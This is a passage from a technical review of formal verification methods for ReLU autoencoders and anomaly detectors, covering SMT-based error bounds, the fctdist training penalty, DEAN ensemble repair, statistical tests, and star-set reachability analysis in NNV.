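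Böing describes the target area as a band of 0.1 around the sine curve. In the definition, however, the band is centred on f(x*), the network's reconstruction of the curve, and the two bands coincide only if the network reproduces the clean curve exactly. If its error there is e, the output is within 0.1 + e of the true curve, so the largest possible deviation still shrinks as long as e is below 0.188. Böing gives no figure for e. Replacing f(x*)ᵢ with x*ᵢ in the formula would avoid the problem by testing directly whether the output is close to the clean curve.

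The proof also doesn't show whether the network improves inputs that are already good. An input that differs from the curve by only 0.05 could have an output that differs from f(x*) by 0.09. Böing notes that proving denoising inside the target area would take another query with a smaller δ.

Still, this ball probably covers far more of the realistic inputs than the boxes in the 2020 experiments did. If the noise is independent across readings with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the earlier sine data, about 89 percent of noisy curves lie in a ball of radius 0.288.

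Böing also varied the amount of noise added in training. He trained ten networks at each noise level and measured their robustness radii. The average radius rose with the noise level, which suggests that the radius measures something that denoising training is meant to improve. But networks trained with the same amount of noise had widely different radii. The definition of the radius involves no randomness, so Böing attributes the spread to training, which starts from random weights. A radius proved for one network therefore doesn't carry over to another trained the same way.

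### A penalty on differences between affine pieces

An SMT solver has to consider both states of a ReLU only if the ReLU is active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. Otherwise, one of the states is impossible. A network with few affine pieces around the reference input is therefore easier to verify than a network of the same size with many. Most research on speeding up verification tries to improve the solver, but Böing and Müller changed the training by adding a penalty they call fctdist, for "function distance".

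For each training input x, the penalty takes four steps to compute:

1. Run x through the network and note which ReLUs are active. This determines the affine function f(z) = Uz + B that applies on the piece containing x.
2. Find the distance from x to each border where a ReLU would switch. On the current piece, the ReLU's weighted sum has the form V·z + a, so the straight-line distance is |V·x + a| / ‖V‖₂.
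3. Choose the k nearest borders and compute the affine functions U₁z + B₁, …, Uₖz + Bₖ that apply on the other side of each.
4. Average the differences between these functions and the current one:

fctdist(x, λ) = (λ/k) Σᵢ (‖Uᵢ − U‖_F + ‖Bᵢ − B‖₂).

Here ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Training minimises ‖x − f(x)‖₂² + fctdist(x, λ). The distance in step 2 is exact for the nearest border but only approximate for those further away, because borders can bend where they meet other borders.

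The two-input network from the first section, with h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and output (2h, −2h), is a simple example of the penalty. At x = (0.5, 0) the ReLU is active, and U has entries 2, −2, −2 and 2. The only border is the diagonal x₁ = x₂, about 0.35 away. On the other side the output is always zero, so U₁ is all zeros. B and B₁ are both zero, so the penalty is λ times √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4), or 4λ.

In a network with one hidden layer, the matrix part of the penalty for each ReLU equals the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. In the example these lengths are √2 and 2√2, so the product is again 4. Training can reduce this product by shrinking either vector, but only shrinking the incoming one helps the solver. If the incoming weights shrink while the neuron's added constant stays the same, the border moves away from x, perhaps out of the region. If the outgoing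 weights shrink, the two affine functions become more alike but the border stays where it is, so the solver must still consider both states of the ReLU. The penalty therefore doesn't guarantee faster verification, and the evidence that it helps comes from experiments.

In a small experiment with two-dimensional data, Böing sampled 3,000 inputs and counted the affine functions that applied to them. He found 430 for a network trained without the penalty and 110 for one trained with it.

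### Running times with 100 to 200 ReLUs

For the main speed test, Böing trained autoencoders with 100 to 200 ReLUs on sine curves, both with and without the penalty. He trained ten networks for each setting and verified each one ten times, because the solver's running time varies even on the same problem.

Without the penalty, the average running time and the estimated number of affine pieces around the sine curve both rose steeply with the number of ReLUs, but with it they rose much less. The largest average speed-up was 21 times for robustness and 16 times for the worst-case error.

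Böing argues that the fctdist penalty makes verification itself easier, because it speeds up the search for a worst-case error as well as robustness proofs. Networks trained with fctdist are also more robust, which could make robustness proofs quicker but would not explain the faster search for a worst-case error. The drop in the number of pieces fits Böing's argument.

The penalty also made running times more predictable. Without it, the standard deviation of the running time grew along with the average. Böing traced this variation to the solver by running it repeatedly on one fixed network, where the times varied as much as they did across different networks. A single SMT solver timing is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify.

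Even the networks without the penalty took only minutes to verify on average, much less than Z3 had needed for five ReLUs in 2020. The switch to Marabou probably explains much of the speedup.

The penalty slows training because every step has to compute several affine functions and the distances to their borders. Böing argues that the time saved in verification makes up for this if the user verifies the network often enough. In two autoencoders that he examined, only about 1 percent of the possible activation patterns can occur. He suggests that users who check many properties of the same network could save time by finding those patterns once and skipping the others in every later query.

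### Seven training methods on five datasets

Böing then compared fctdist with other ways of training on five public sets of time series: two from the motion sensors of a robot dog, one of bone outlines from X-ray images, one of heartbeats, and one of environmental sensor readings. The networks had between 65 and 84 inputs and three hidden layers of 25, 5 and 25 ReLUs. Each dataset has two classes, and the average of each class served as a reference input, for ten in total. The tolerance δ was 0.1, and the worst-case error was taken over the ball of radius 0.1.

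| Method | What it changes in training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | Nothing; squared error only | Baseline |
| fctdist | Penalises differences between neighbouring affine functions | Radii about twice as large as with other methods; shortest running times; every run succeeded |
| mmr | Penalises borders that are close to the training input | No fewer pieces, no larger radii, no faster verification |
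| L2 penalty | Penalises large weights | Many runs failed for numerical reasons |
| Dropout | Switches off random neurons at each step | Most pieces and longest running times; many timeouts |
| Denoising | Adds noise to the input but not to the target | Radii about half as large as with fctdist |
| Robust autoencoder | Separates the data into a clean part and a noise part | No larger radii; higher worst-case errors |

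The poor result for mmr surprised Böing, because it also relies on affine pieces. The method is meant to enlarge the piece around each training input by pushing its borders away, but the number of pieces around the reference inputs did not fall.

Dropout and L2 penalties, two of the most common methods in machine learning, both caused problems for verification. Dropout produced so many affine pieces that verification often reached the 300-second time limit. The L2 penalty made some weights so small that the solver had rounding problems. Böing suspects that these rounding problems are specific to the solver he used and that better software may remove them. The software is less likely to explain the timeouts with dropout, since those networks did have more pieces.

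Networks trained with fctdist also had the lowest worst-case errors in most cases, although the penalty doesn't include the reconstruction error. This may be because a network learns to reconstruct its training inputs, and if its affine function changes little around one of them, it will treat nearby inputs in much the same way.

None of the radii was large enough to prove denoising on real data. Even with fctdist, every radius was smaller than the tolerance of 0.1, and the averages across all methods were mostly between 0.02 and 0.06. The identity network, which copies its input, would have a radius of exactly 0.1, so by this measure the trained autoencoders were less stable than it around the class averages. The sine-curve proof may have succeeded because all the training data were noisy copies of a single curve, so the network could map a large region to nearly one output. Real recordings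 within a class vary, and an autoencoder has to preserve some of that variation.

Böing expects that a larger λ would produce networks that provably denoise, but warns that it might make the latent codes less useful. He found no such damage at the settings he used. When he gave the codes to three standard classifiers (nearest neighbours, naive Bayes and a random forest), their accuracy did not differ significantly between the seven training methods.

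That test of quality is narrow, since it covers only the codes, not the reconstructions, and it may be easy to pass. If fctdist were zero everywhere, the network would be a single affine function, and the best affine autoencoder under squared error is principal component analysis, a classical method for compressing data. If a linear code is enough to separate the classes in these datasets, a network can lose most of its affine pieces without losing accuracy. The result could differ for data that need a more complicated code. Böing says that the size of the effects depends on many settings and that the experiments show only general trends.

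### Later methods and their cost

The fctdist penalty is based on borders close to the training inputs, but a verifier has to determine which ReLUs can switch inside a given ball. Later methods target this switching directly. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) trains image classifiers so that as many neurons as possible stay in the same state throughout the ball around a training image. At each step, a gradient search looks for a nearby image that changes the neurons' behavior as much as possible, and training then reduces that change.

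Liu and colleagues' largest network for handwritten digits had about 1.9 million parameters. For changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, a leading verifier with a limit of 120 seconds proved 46.3 percent of the test properties, compared with 2.3 percent for the best of three other training methods. Test accuracy was 99.0 percent, against 99.1 to 99.3 percent for the others. At 0.3 per pixel, the verifier proved nothing for any of the networks. Liu and colleagues had fixed the state of more than half the ReLUs in theirs, but the rest still left too many combinations to check.

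Networks that predict numbers are closer to autoencoders than classifiers are, because they too minimise a squared error. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, studies such networks as stand-ins for a complicated function inside an optimisation problem. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound L and an upper bound U on each neuron's weighted sum over the whole input box. The neuron needs a 0-or-1 variable in the mixed-integer formulation only if L is negative and U is positive, and the size of L and U determines how loose the relaxation is. Gradient methods can handle the calculation of L and U from the weights, so training can directly penalise wide intervals and neurons whose bounds have opposite signs.

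Tsay reports that such penalties can make the resulting problems up to 10,000 times faster to solve, with competitive accuracy. But these networks have a single output, and an autoencoder has as many outputs as inputs, so the speedup may be smaller for autoencoders.

The largest autoencoders to have had this kind of training are sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret language models. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a language model's internal activations using a hidden layer much wider than its input, with only a few hidden neurons active at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved upper bounds, denoted δ, on the L∞ reconstruction error of such networks. One of the networks, for OpenAI's GPT-2, has 768 inputs and 24,576 hidden ReLUs. Their verifier is sound but incomplete, so its bounds may be well above the true worst-case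 error.

Ladner and Althoff retrained this autoencoder with a method that encloses all possible outputs over a region and penalises the size of the enclosure. On regions built from paraphrases of test sentences, the proven bound fell by about 90 percent. For balls of a fixed radius, the effect depended on the radius, as the median bounds show:

| Input radius ε | Original network | After adversarial training | After enclosure-based training |
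|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.98 | 30.22 | 30.38 |
| 0.05 | 67.71 | 40.59 | 40.26 |
| 0.1 | 320.36 | 173.97 | 94.60 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

Retraining nearly tripled the bound at a radius of 0.01. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The retrained network's bound rises only from about 30 to 40 when the radius grows fivefold, so most of the bound is probably error that the network already makes on the undisturbed input. The retrained network also uses an average of only 13.9 hidden neurons on an undisturbed input, down from 74.4 before retraining, so it has less to reconstruct the input with.

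For very small disturbances, the original network therefore has the better guarantee, even though it is harder to verify. A classification test on the latent codes, like the one in Böing's thesis, could miss that the reconstructions have become worse, because the codes can still separate two classes.

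## Anomaly detectors: proving that an alarm will or will not be raised

For a compressor or a denoiser, the reconstruction error measures how well the network performs, but an anomaly detector uses it as an anomaly score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds an alarm threshold τ. Engineers usually set τ from the mean and standard deviation of the errors on normal training data, or from the distribution of errors during validation, as *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) describes.

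The threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no answer, which a solver can check over a whole region. If the largest error over a region of normal inputs is at most τ, the detector never raises a false alarm there. If the smallest error over a region of anomalies is above τ, the detector never misses an anomaly there. Ruling out false alarms takes a single QUGA-style query with t = τ, because the solver only has to show that the error never exceeds τ, not find its exact maximum. Ruling out missed alarms needs a different formula.

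### The smallest error in a region

Only the error part of the formula changes. An input has an L∞ error below t if every coordinate is off by less than t, so the solver looks for an input with

xⱼ − yⱼ < t and yⱼ − xⱼ < t for every coordinate j.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, every input in the region has an error of at least t. Bisecting on t then finds the smallest error, and the lower end of the final interval is the safe value to report. One query with "≤ τ" in place of "< t" is enough to prove that the alarm always sounds.

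This query is simpler than the one for the largest error because its error part contains no "or". Once the state of each ReLU is fixed, one linear program is enough to answer it. The autoencoders in the 2020 experiments, with 35 inputs and five ReLUs, therefore need at most 32 linear programs instead of 2,240. The smallest error is harder to find by guessing, because it can be anywhere in an affine piece, while the largest is always at a corner.

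The two-input network from the first section, with h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and output (2h, −2h), illustrates both proofs. Suppose τ = 1.25. In the box where x₁ runs from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −1 to −0.5, the ReLU is always active and the errors in the two coordinates are x₁ − 2x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. Both are smallest at (0.5, −0.5), where they equal 1.5, so every input in this box raises an alarm. In the box where x₁ runs from −1 to 0 and x₂ from 0 to 1, the output is always (0, 0) and the error is at most 1, so no input in this box raises an alarm.

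Many detectors score inputs by their mean squared error instead of the L∞ error. An upper bound of w on the L∞ error caps the mean squared error at w², which is often enough to rule out false alarms. But a lower bound of t on the L∞ error guarantees a mean squared error of only t²/N over N coordinates, which may be too low to prove that an alarm will be raised. For example, the guaranteed score is only 0.0025 when N = 100 and t = 0.5. The mean absolute error avoids this problem because linear constraints can express it exactly.

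### Error landscapes

A large region usually contains both inputs that raise an alarm and inputs that don't, so neither proof succeeds on the whole region. An error landscape splits the region into parts and bounds the error in each part from above and below. The procedure repeatedly picks the part with the widest gap between its bounds, cuts it in two, and runs both searches again on the pieces. It stops when every gap is smaller than a chosen value.

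Cuts parallel to the axes give boxes that are easy to describe. Cutting between the inputs with the largest and smallest errors is meant to reach narrow gaps with fewer pieces.

If the square from −1 to 1 is cut into quarters, the two-input network's largest error is 1 in the upper left quarter, 2 in the upper right and lower left, and 3 in the lower right. The smallest error is zero in all four, because they share the point (0, 0), which the network reconstructs exactly. The box with errors between 1.5 and 3 appears only after further cuts in the lower right quarter.

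A user who only cares about alarms can stop splitting a part once its upper bound is at most τ or its lower bound is above τ. Parts that contain the boundary between alarm and no alarm will always remain undecided, but the user can make them as small as desired by splitting further. More parts require more solver runs, and cutting every axis of a 35-dimensional box just once produces about 34 billion parts, so a detailed landscape is realistic only in a few dimensions.

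A related procedure bounds the region that the detector classifies as normal. It starts with a small box, uses the solver to find an input outside the box with an error of at most τ, and enlarges the box to include that input. It repeats this until no such input exists. This works only if the normal region is bounded. For Bouman and Heskes's autoencoder, which has zero error arbitrarily far from the data, the box would keep growing.

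Both procedures analyze the detector, not the data, so a proof that every input in a box raises an alarm does not show that those inputs are anomalies.

### Splitting a detector into small networks

The most detailed experiments on alarm thresholds mainly concern a detector that is not an autoencoder. Böing, Klüttermann and Müller (2022), in *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection*, verified DEAN ("deep ensemble anomaly detection"), which combines the scores of many small ReLU networks. Each of these submodels receives a few randomly chosen features of the input and has a single output. Training pushes the output towards 1 on normal data. After training, the submodel's average output on the training data becomes its target q, and its deviation on an input x is |f(x) − q|. The anomaly score is the root mean square of the deviations of all m submodels:

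Anom(x) = √( (1/m) Σᵢ (fᵢ(x) − qᵢ)² ).

The neurons have no added constants, which could let a submodel learn to output 1 for every input and detect nothing. Without these constants, multiplying the input by a positive number c also multiplies the output by c. If all targets are 1 and an input has a score of s, the triangle inequality shows that c times that input has a score of at least |c − 1| − cs. Doubling an input with a score of 0.15 therefore raises the score to at least 0.7. DEAN thus avoids the failure in Bouman and Heskes's example, where scaling up a normal input leaves the error at zero.

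Böing and colleagues call a detector robust at a normal input x* if the largest score in the L∞ ball of radius ε around x* is below τ. This property covers only false alarms, not whether a small change could hide an anomaly.

To bound the largest score, they first find each submodel's largest deviation in the ball, using an SMT solver and a bisection as in QUGA. For example, take a submodel with three inputs:

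h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂ + x₃),  h₂ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃),  f(x) = 0.25h₁ + 0.25h₂.

At x* = (1, 2, 1), the output equals the target, 1. Within a radius of 0.1, both ReLUs stay active and the output is 0.75x₁ + 0.375x₂ − 0.5x₃. The largest deviation is therefore 0.1 × (0.75 + 0.375 + 0.5) = 0.1625.

If wᵢ is the largest deviation of submodel i, the score of the whole ensemble cannot exceed

√( (1/m) Σᵢ wᵢ² ).

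If this bound is below τ, the detector is robust at x*. A strict proof requires adding the search accuracy a to the bound. The method solves m small problems instead of one large one, and its running time grows in proportion to m.

### How much the separate maxima overstate the score

The bound can be too high because the submodels may reach their maximum deviations on different inputs, while the ensemble scores one input at a time. Suppose an ensemble has two submodels that share a feature x between −0.1 and 0.1, with deviations 0.1 + x and 0.1 − x. Each deviation can reach 0.2, so the combined bound is 0.2. But when one deviation is 0.2, the other is zero. The true score is √(0.01 + x²), which is at most about 0.141. With τ = 0.15, the detector never raises a false alarm in this region, but the method cannot prove this.

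The same problem affects the lower bound on the score. Each deviation can fall to zero on its own, so combining the two minima gives a bound of zero, although the true score is never below 0.1.

No pair of submodels can give a looser upper bound than this, relative to the true maximum. With m submodels, the bound is at most √m times the true maximum. If w is the largest deviation any submodel can have, the input that causes it gives a score of at least w/√m, even if every other deviation is zero, and the bound is never more than w. For 1,000 submodels, this still allows a bound about 32 times the true maximum.

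To find out how large the gap is in practice, Böing and colleagues combine the submodels' worst inputs into one attack on the ensemble. These inputs usually lie at corners of the ball, where every feature is either raised or lowered by ε. For each feature, the submodels that use it take a majority vote on the direction. The ensemble's score on the resulting input is one the detector can actually produce, so it is a lower bound on the largest score. If it is above τ, the attack has succeeded and the detector is not robust. In the two-submodel example, the vote is tied, and either direction gives a score of 0.141.

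Böing and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, using an ensemble of 1,000 submodels that each saw 32 of the 784 pixels. An average pixel goes to about 41 submodels, so the submodels could easily have disagreed, but the upper and lower bounds differed by less than 2 percent on all 20 images. The result is hard to interpret because they do not state the radius ε. As ε shrinks, both bounds approach the score of the undisturbed image, so the gap would be small for any ensemble if the radius were small enough.

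### Repairing an ensemble by removing submodels

The separate maxima also show which submodels cause a high bound. The repair method removes submodels one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest maximum deviation, until the bound falls to τ or below. It needs no retraining or labelled anomalies. It fails if even the most stable submodel can deviate by more than τ.

For one digit image and a threshold of 0.15, the method kept 856 of the 1,000 submodels. Removing the other 144 hardly changed the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, which Böing and colleagues used to measure detection quality. They could have removed more than half of the submodels before the AUC dropped sharply. Removing the 144 submodels also lowered the bounds for other normal images, which suggests that the same few submodels are unstable around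 many images.

They repeated the repair on eight other datasets, with ten ensembles of 100 submodels and 20 inputs for each. On average, the method removed fewer than 10 percent of the submodels. For nine inputs out of ten it removed at most 22 percent, but a few inputs required removing more than half. Making an ensemble robust at several inputs means repeating the procedure, and the number of removed submodels grows. The ensembles kept most of their submodels after ten repairs, but those repairs were for the ten easiest inputs for each ensemble.

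The repaired detector may catch fewer anomalies even if its AUC is stable. The AUC depends on the ranking of the scores and not on τ, which the repair keeps fixed. Removing the submodels with the largest deviations will tend to lower all scores, so some anomalies may fall below τ. Böing and colleagues do not report a comparison of detection rates at τ before and after the repair, so it is unclear whether this happens. Lowering τ to match the new scores could restore the detection rate, but the proof would then have to hold for the lower threshold.

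The results also depend on how τ was chosen. In these experiments, 80 percent of the training inputs scored at or below τ, so the detector raises an alarm on the other 20 percent even without any disturbance. Most practical detectors would need a higher threshold, which would make it easier to prove that there are no false alarms but also easier to miss anomalies.

### Why the autoencoder ensemble was harder to verify

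Böing and colleagues compared DEAN with two other detectors on the eight datasets. RandNet is an ensemble of autoencoders whose score is the median of their L2 reconstruction errors. DeepSVDD is a single larger network trained to map normal inputs close to a fixed point, and its score is the L2 distance from that point. The AUC values were:

| Dataset | Features | RandNet | DEAN | DeepSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
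| pageblocks | 10 | 0.923 | 0.958 | 0.875 |
| segment | 18 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| steelplates | 27 | 0.752 | 0.733 | 0.718 |
| wbc | 30 | 0.941 | 0.975 | 0.934 |
| satellite | 36 | 0.832 | 0.820 | 0.823 |
| qsarbiodeg | 39 | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| gasdrift | 128 | 0.979 | 0.932 | 0.956 |
| har | 561 | 0.979 | 0.953 | 0.937 |
| Average | | 0.910 | 0.889 | 0.883 |

RandNet was the best detector on five of the eight datasets, although Böing and colleagues had picked datasets on which all three methods did about equally well. In *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection*, Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025) tested DEAN without repair on 121 datasets and found it competitive with 19 other methods.

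The detectors ranked in the opposite order for robustness. Böing and colleagues define the change ratio as the upper bound on the score divided by τ, and a ratio below 1 proves that a detector is robust. DEAN had the lowest ratio on every dataset, often 1 or less. RandNet's ratios were more than 100 times higher, too high for removing submodels to help.

Part of this difference comes from the method of proof. The SMT solver cannot handle the L2 norm, so the method bounds each autoencoder's L2 error by √N times its worst-case L∞ error, where N is the number of features. This overstates the error by a factor of at most √N, or about 11 for the 128 features of gasdrift, so it cannot explain all of a hundredfold difference. The rest could come from real instability or from taking the median of separate maxima, which the autoencoders may reach on different inputs. The experiment cannot distinguish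 between the two. A single autoencoder that used its L∞ error as the score would need neither the conversion nor the median, so its worst-case error could be compared directly with τ.

DEAN was also faster to verify on datasets with many features. RandNet's verification time rose steeply with the number of features, and it timed out on the dataset with 561 features. DeepSVDD's verification time rose less steeply. DEAN's stayed the same on all eight datasets because every submodel had the same number of inputs and ReLUs, but DEAN took longer than the alternatives on some of the smaller datasets. The submodels can be verified in parallel, which would reduce the waiting time.

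Böing and colleagues write that they know of no other algorithm that achieves verification in less than exponential time, but interval arithmetic does so with a single pass through the network, although its bounds are usually much looser. DEAN also gives up completeness for its constant running time. The solver settles every question about a single submodel, but the combined bound can leave the question about the whole detector open.

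### Statistical guarantees

Statistical methods bound how often a detector is wrong, under assumptions about the data, rather than covering every input in a region. Tran, Nguyen and Vo (2025) developed one such method, STAND-DA, in *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation*. It is for detectors that have little data of their own and use data from a related source.

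In one example, a hospital with few patient records wants to find people with heart disease, using records from a second hospital that has many. One network maps the records of both hospitals to a common representation. An autoencoder then reconstructs the mapped records, and the detector flags the 5 percent with the largest reconstruction errors. It flags this many even if every patient is healthy, so each flagged record needs a further test.

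The test checks whether the flagged record differs from the average of the unflagged ones by more than noise would explain. An ordinary p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a difference at least this large, is misleading because the detector flagged the record for being unusual. STAND-DA corrects for this by considering only data for which the detector would have flagged the same records.

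The method varies the data along a single line and uses the same affine pieces as formal verification. Because the networks are piecewise affine, the line divides into intervals on which every ReLU keeps its state and the ranking of the errors stays the same. The program checks each interval along the line and keeps those where the detector flags the same records. It calculates the p-value from the part of the noise distribution that lies on these intervals. This search covers only one dimension, whereas an SMT solver has to cover a region with many dimensions.

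With a target of 5 percent, the false positive rate was 5.0 percent in a series of 120 repetitions and 5.2 percent in a series of 240. With the ordinary p-value, the rates were 45 and 70 percent.

The guarantee holds if the noise is Gaussian and its covariance (how much the noise in each measurement varies, and how it varies with the noise in the others) is known or can be estimated from separate data. The test counts a record as normal only if it has the same true values as the average unflagged record and differs from it only by noise. A healthy patient whose true values differ from that average is an anomaly by this definition, so flagging that patient would not count as a false positive. Tran and colleagues also try to keep missed anomalies rare, but they guarantee no limit on them.

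The search along the line is not exhaustive either. The program searches only a limited stretch and jumps a small distance, such as 0.001, past the end of each interval, so it can miss an interval shorter than that. The effect on a p-value is probably negligible, but such gaps would invalidate a formal proof.

The two kinds of guarantee suit different threats. STAND-DA needs no reference input or radius and applies to any record, provided the noise assumptions hold. An attacker who chooses the input breaks those assumptions, and only a proof over the whole region covers that case.

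### Detectors that attackers try to evade

In network intrusion detection, missed alarms are the main concern, because attackers shape their traffic to keep its score below τ. The literature of 2025 and 2026 still appears to contain no formal proofs for autoencoder-based intrusion detectors. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes a defence that tries to recognise evasion attempts, and supports it with test results rather than proofs.

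A proof would need a region containing every variant of an attack that still works. A ball with the same radius in every direction is a poor fit, because an attacker may be able to change some features freely, such as packet timing, while changing others would make the attack fail. A box with a different width for each feature would be more realistic. The formula for the smallest error applies to such a box without modification, but RandNet's timeout at 561 features suggests that an exact solver would have difficulty with detectors that use many features.

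## Reachable output sets under input faults

Reachability analysis passes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network one layer at a time, whereas an SMT solver searches for a single input that breaks a property. The resulting reachable set contains every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs. If no point in this set violates the property, the property holds for every allowed input.

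Suppose a sensor fault corrupts part of a signal, and an autoencoder has to restore the signal before a controller acts on it. The input set for reachability analysis contains every version of the signal that the fault could produce. Verification succeeds if every reachable output lies in an allowed band around the undisturbed signal. Pal and Johnson carry out this analysis with NNV, an open-source MATLAB tool, in *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool*.

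### Star sets

NNV represents most sets as star sets. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and a list of linear inequalities on m numbers α₁, …, αₘ. It contains every point

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose α values satisfy the inequalities. For example, the square where x₁ and x₂ both run from −1 to 1 has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the inequalities −1 ≤ α₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ α₂ ≤ 1. A spike of unknown height at reading 40 of a signal needs only one basis vector, with a 1 in position 40 and zeros elsewhere.

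An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and basis vectors are images. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for image classifiers. Pal and Johnson call their version for signals a Signalstar, but it is the plain star set that ImageStars extended, because its centre and basis vectors are ordinary lists of numbers.

Star sets are popular because they are easy to carry through affine layers. A layer that computes Wx + d turns the centre c into Wc + d and each basis vector vᵢ into Wvᵢ, and leaves the inequalities unchanged. The older approach described each set by inequalities on the coordinates, which are harder to carry through a layer. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), exact analysis with star sets was more than 70 times faster than its developers' earlier method on networks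 for aircraft collision avoidance.

### One affine layer and one ReLU layer

The two-input network from the first section, h = max(0, x₁ − x₂) with output (2h, −2h), has both kinds of layer. When each input ranges from −1 to 1, x₁ = α₁ and x₂ = α₂. The affine layer computes s = α₁ − α₂, which lies between −2 and 2, so the ReLU can be active or inactive.

The exact method splits the star in two:

- In the active star, the method adds the inequality α₁ ≥ α₂ and sets h = α₁ − α₂. After the output layer, this star is the line segment from (0, 0) to (4, −4).
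- In the inactive star, the method adds α₁ ≤ α₂ and sets h = 0. After the output layer, only the point (0, 0) is left.

The reachable set is the union of the two, which is the segment. The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but N undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ᴺ stars.

The approximate method keeps a single star. It introduces a new variable β for the output of the ReLU and three inequalities:

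β ≥ 0,  β ≥ s,  β ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l),

where l and u are the lowest and highest values of s. On a plot of β against s, these inequalities enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU itself. Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality is β ≤ s/2 + 1, the same line as in the first section. The output is (2β, −2β). With N undecided ReLUs, the star gains N variables and 3N inequalities, so it grows far more slowly than the exact method's collection of stars.

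Finding the exact bounds l and u requires solving two linear programs per neuron. Tran, Bak and colleagues estimate that this would take about 10 hours for a single set of 224 × 224 images with 32 channels, if each program takes 0.01 seconds. NNV therefore computes rough ranges first, then solves linear programs only for neurons that could still be either active or inactive.

NNV also has a relaxed method, which is faster but can produce a larger set. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) states that the relaxed set contains the approximate set, which contains the exact one. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on 20 problems from the collision-avoidance benchmark, with a time limit of 900 seconds. For the interval method, they used a MathWorks library.

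| Method | Proved | Refuted | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.06 s |
| Relaxed star | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 s |
| Approximate star | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 s |
| Exact star | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.23 s |

The approximate method proved more properties than the exact one because the exact method ran out of time on nine of the 20 problems. The exact method's mean time must exclude those nine, since they alone would bring the average over all 20 to at least 405 seconds.

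### Reconstruction error needs the input as well as the output

Reconstruction error compares each output with its own input, but a reachable set does not record which input produced which output. In the two-input network, the output set contains (4, −4) and the input set contains (−1, 1). A verifier given only these two sets would have to allow for this pair, whose points are 5 apart. Plain intervals also give a bound of 5, so computing the output set exactly does not improve the bound. The network returns (4, −4) only for the input (1, −1), where the error is 3, the true maximum.

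Star sets can keep the link between input and output because the same α values describe both. In the first section, the triangle relaxation gave the exact bound of 3 because the upper limit on the first output, α₁ − α₂ + 2, contains the input's α₁, which cancels when the input is subtracted.

The relaxation can overestimate the worst-case error. On the box where x₁ runs from −1 to 0 and x₂ from −0.5 to 0.5, it gives 1.5, but the true value is 1. At the input (−1, −0.5), the ReLU is inactive and the network returns (0, 0), but the triangle relaxation allows β to be as high as 0.25, which would make the first output 0.5.

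| Method | Bound on the square | Bound on the smaller box |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output set, without the link to the input | 5 | 2 |
| Triangle relaxation, with the link | 3 | 1.5 |
| Exact splitting, with the link | 3 | 1 |

In both regions, losing the link costs more than the relaxation does.

Many tools accept only separate limits on inputs and outputs. Users can work around this by adding connections that carry the input to the end of the network, so that the last layer outputs x − f(x). The standard file format for verification problems, VNN-LIB, also used to be an obstacle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, write that version 1.0 could not express properties with linear arithmetic, which would include x₁ − y₁ > t. Version 2.0, released in 2026, can express them and also allows several networks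 in one problem, which would be needed to check whether two heartbeats can share a latent code.

*Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses the link between input and output for classifiers too. It translates the unsafe part of the output set back into a condition on the inputs, so the verifier can discard inputs it has already proved safe and focus on the rest.

Shared variables also matter within the input, as Le and colleagues found with their image decoder. When a radio receiver misjudges the phase of a signal, every received symbol rotates by the same angle. If each coordinate has its own interval, the verifier has to allow for a different rotation of every symbol. For a phase error of up to 10 degrees, two identical symbols at (1, 0) could then differ by 0.35 in their second coordinate, although they actually stay equal. Le and colleagues replaced these intervals with two shared variables for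 the rotation. On their large decoder, this lowered the median proven error bound from 0.46 to 0.27. With a phase error of up to 10 degrees, the number of cases they could prove safe rose from 19 to 192.

### Spike faults in a control loop

Pal and Johnson's property can be checked without knowing which input produced each output, because it compares every output with the same undisturbed signal x*. For the two-input network with x* = (0, 0), the output set alone gives the exact maximum deviation, 4. The property also fits the task better than reconstruction error does, since an autoencoder that correctly removes a spike will have a large reconstruction error at that reading.

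Researchers at the Technical University of Munich supplied the data and the application. A sensor sends a signal to an autoencoder, which passes its reconstruction to a controller that accepts only a certain range of values. Each signal has 100 readings, scaled by their minimum and maximum. The autoencoder has two encoder layers, one latent layer and two decoder layers. Pal and Johnson trained it on 2,057 signals and set aside 363 for testing.

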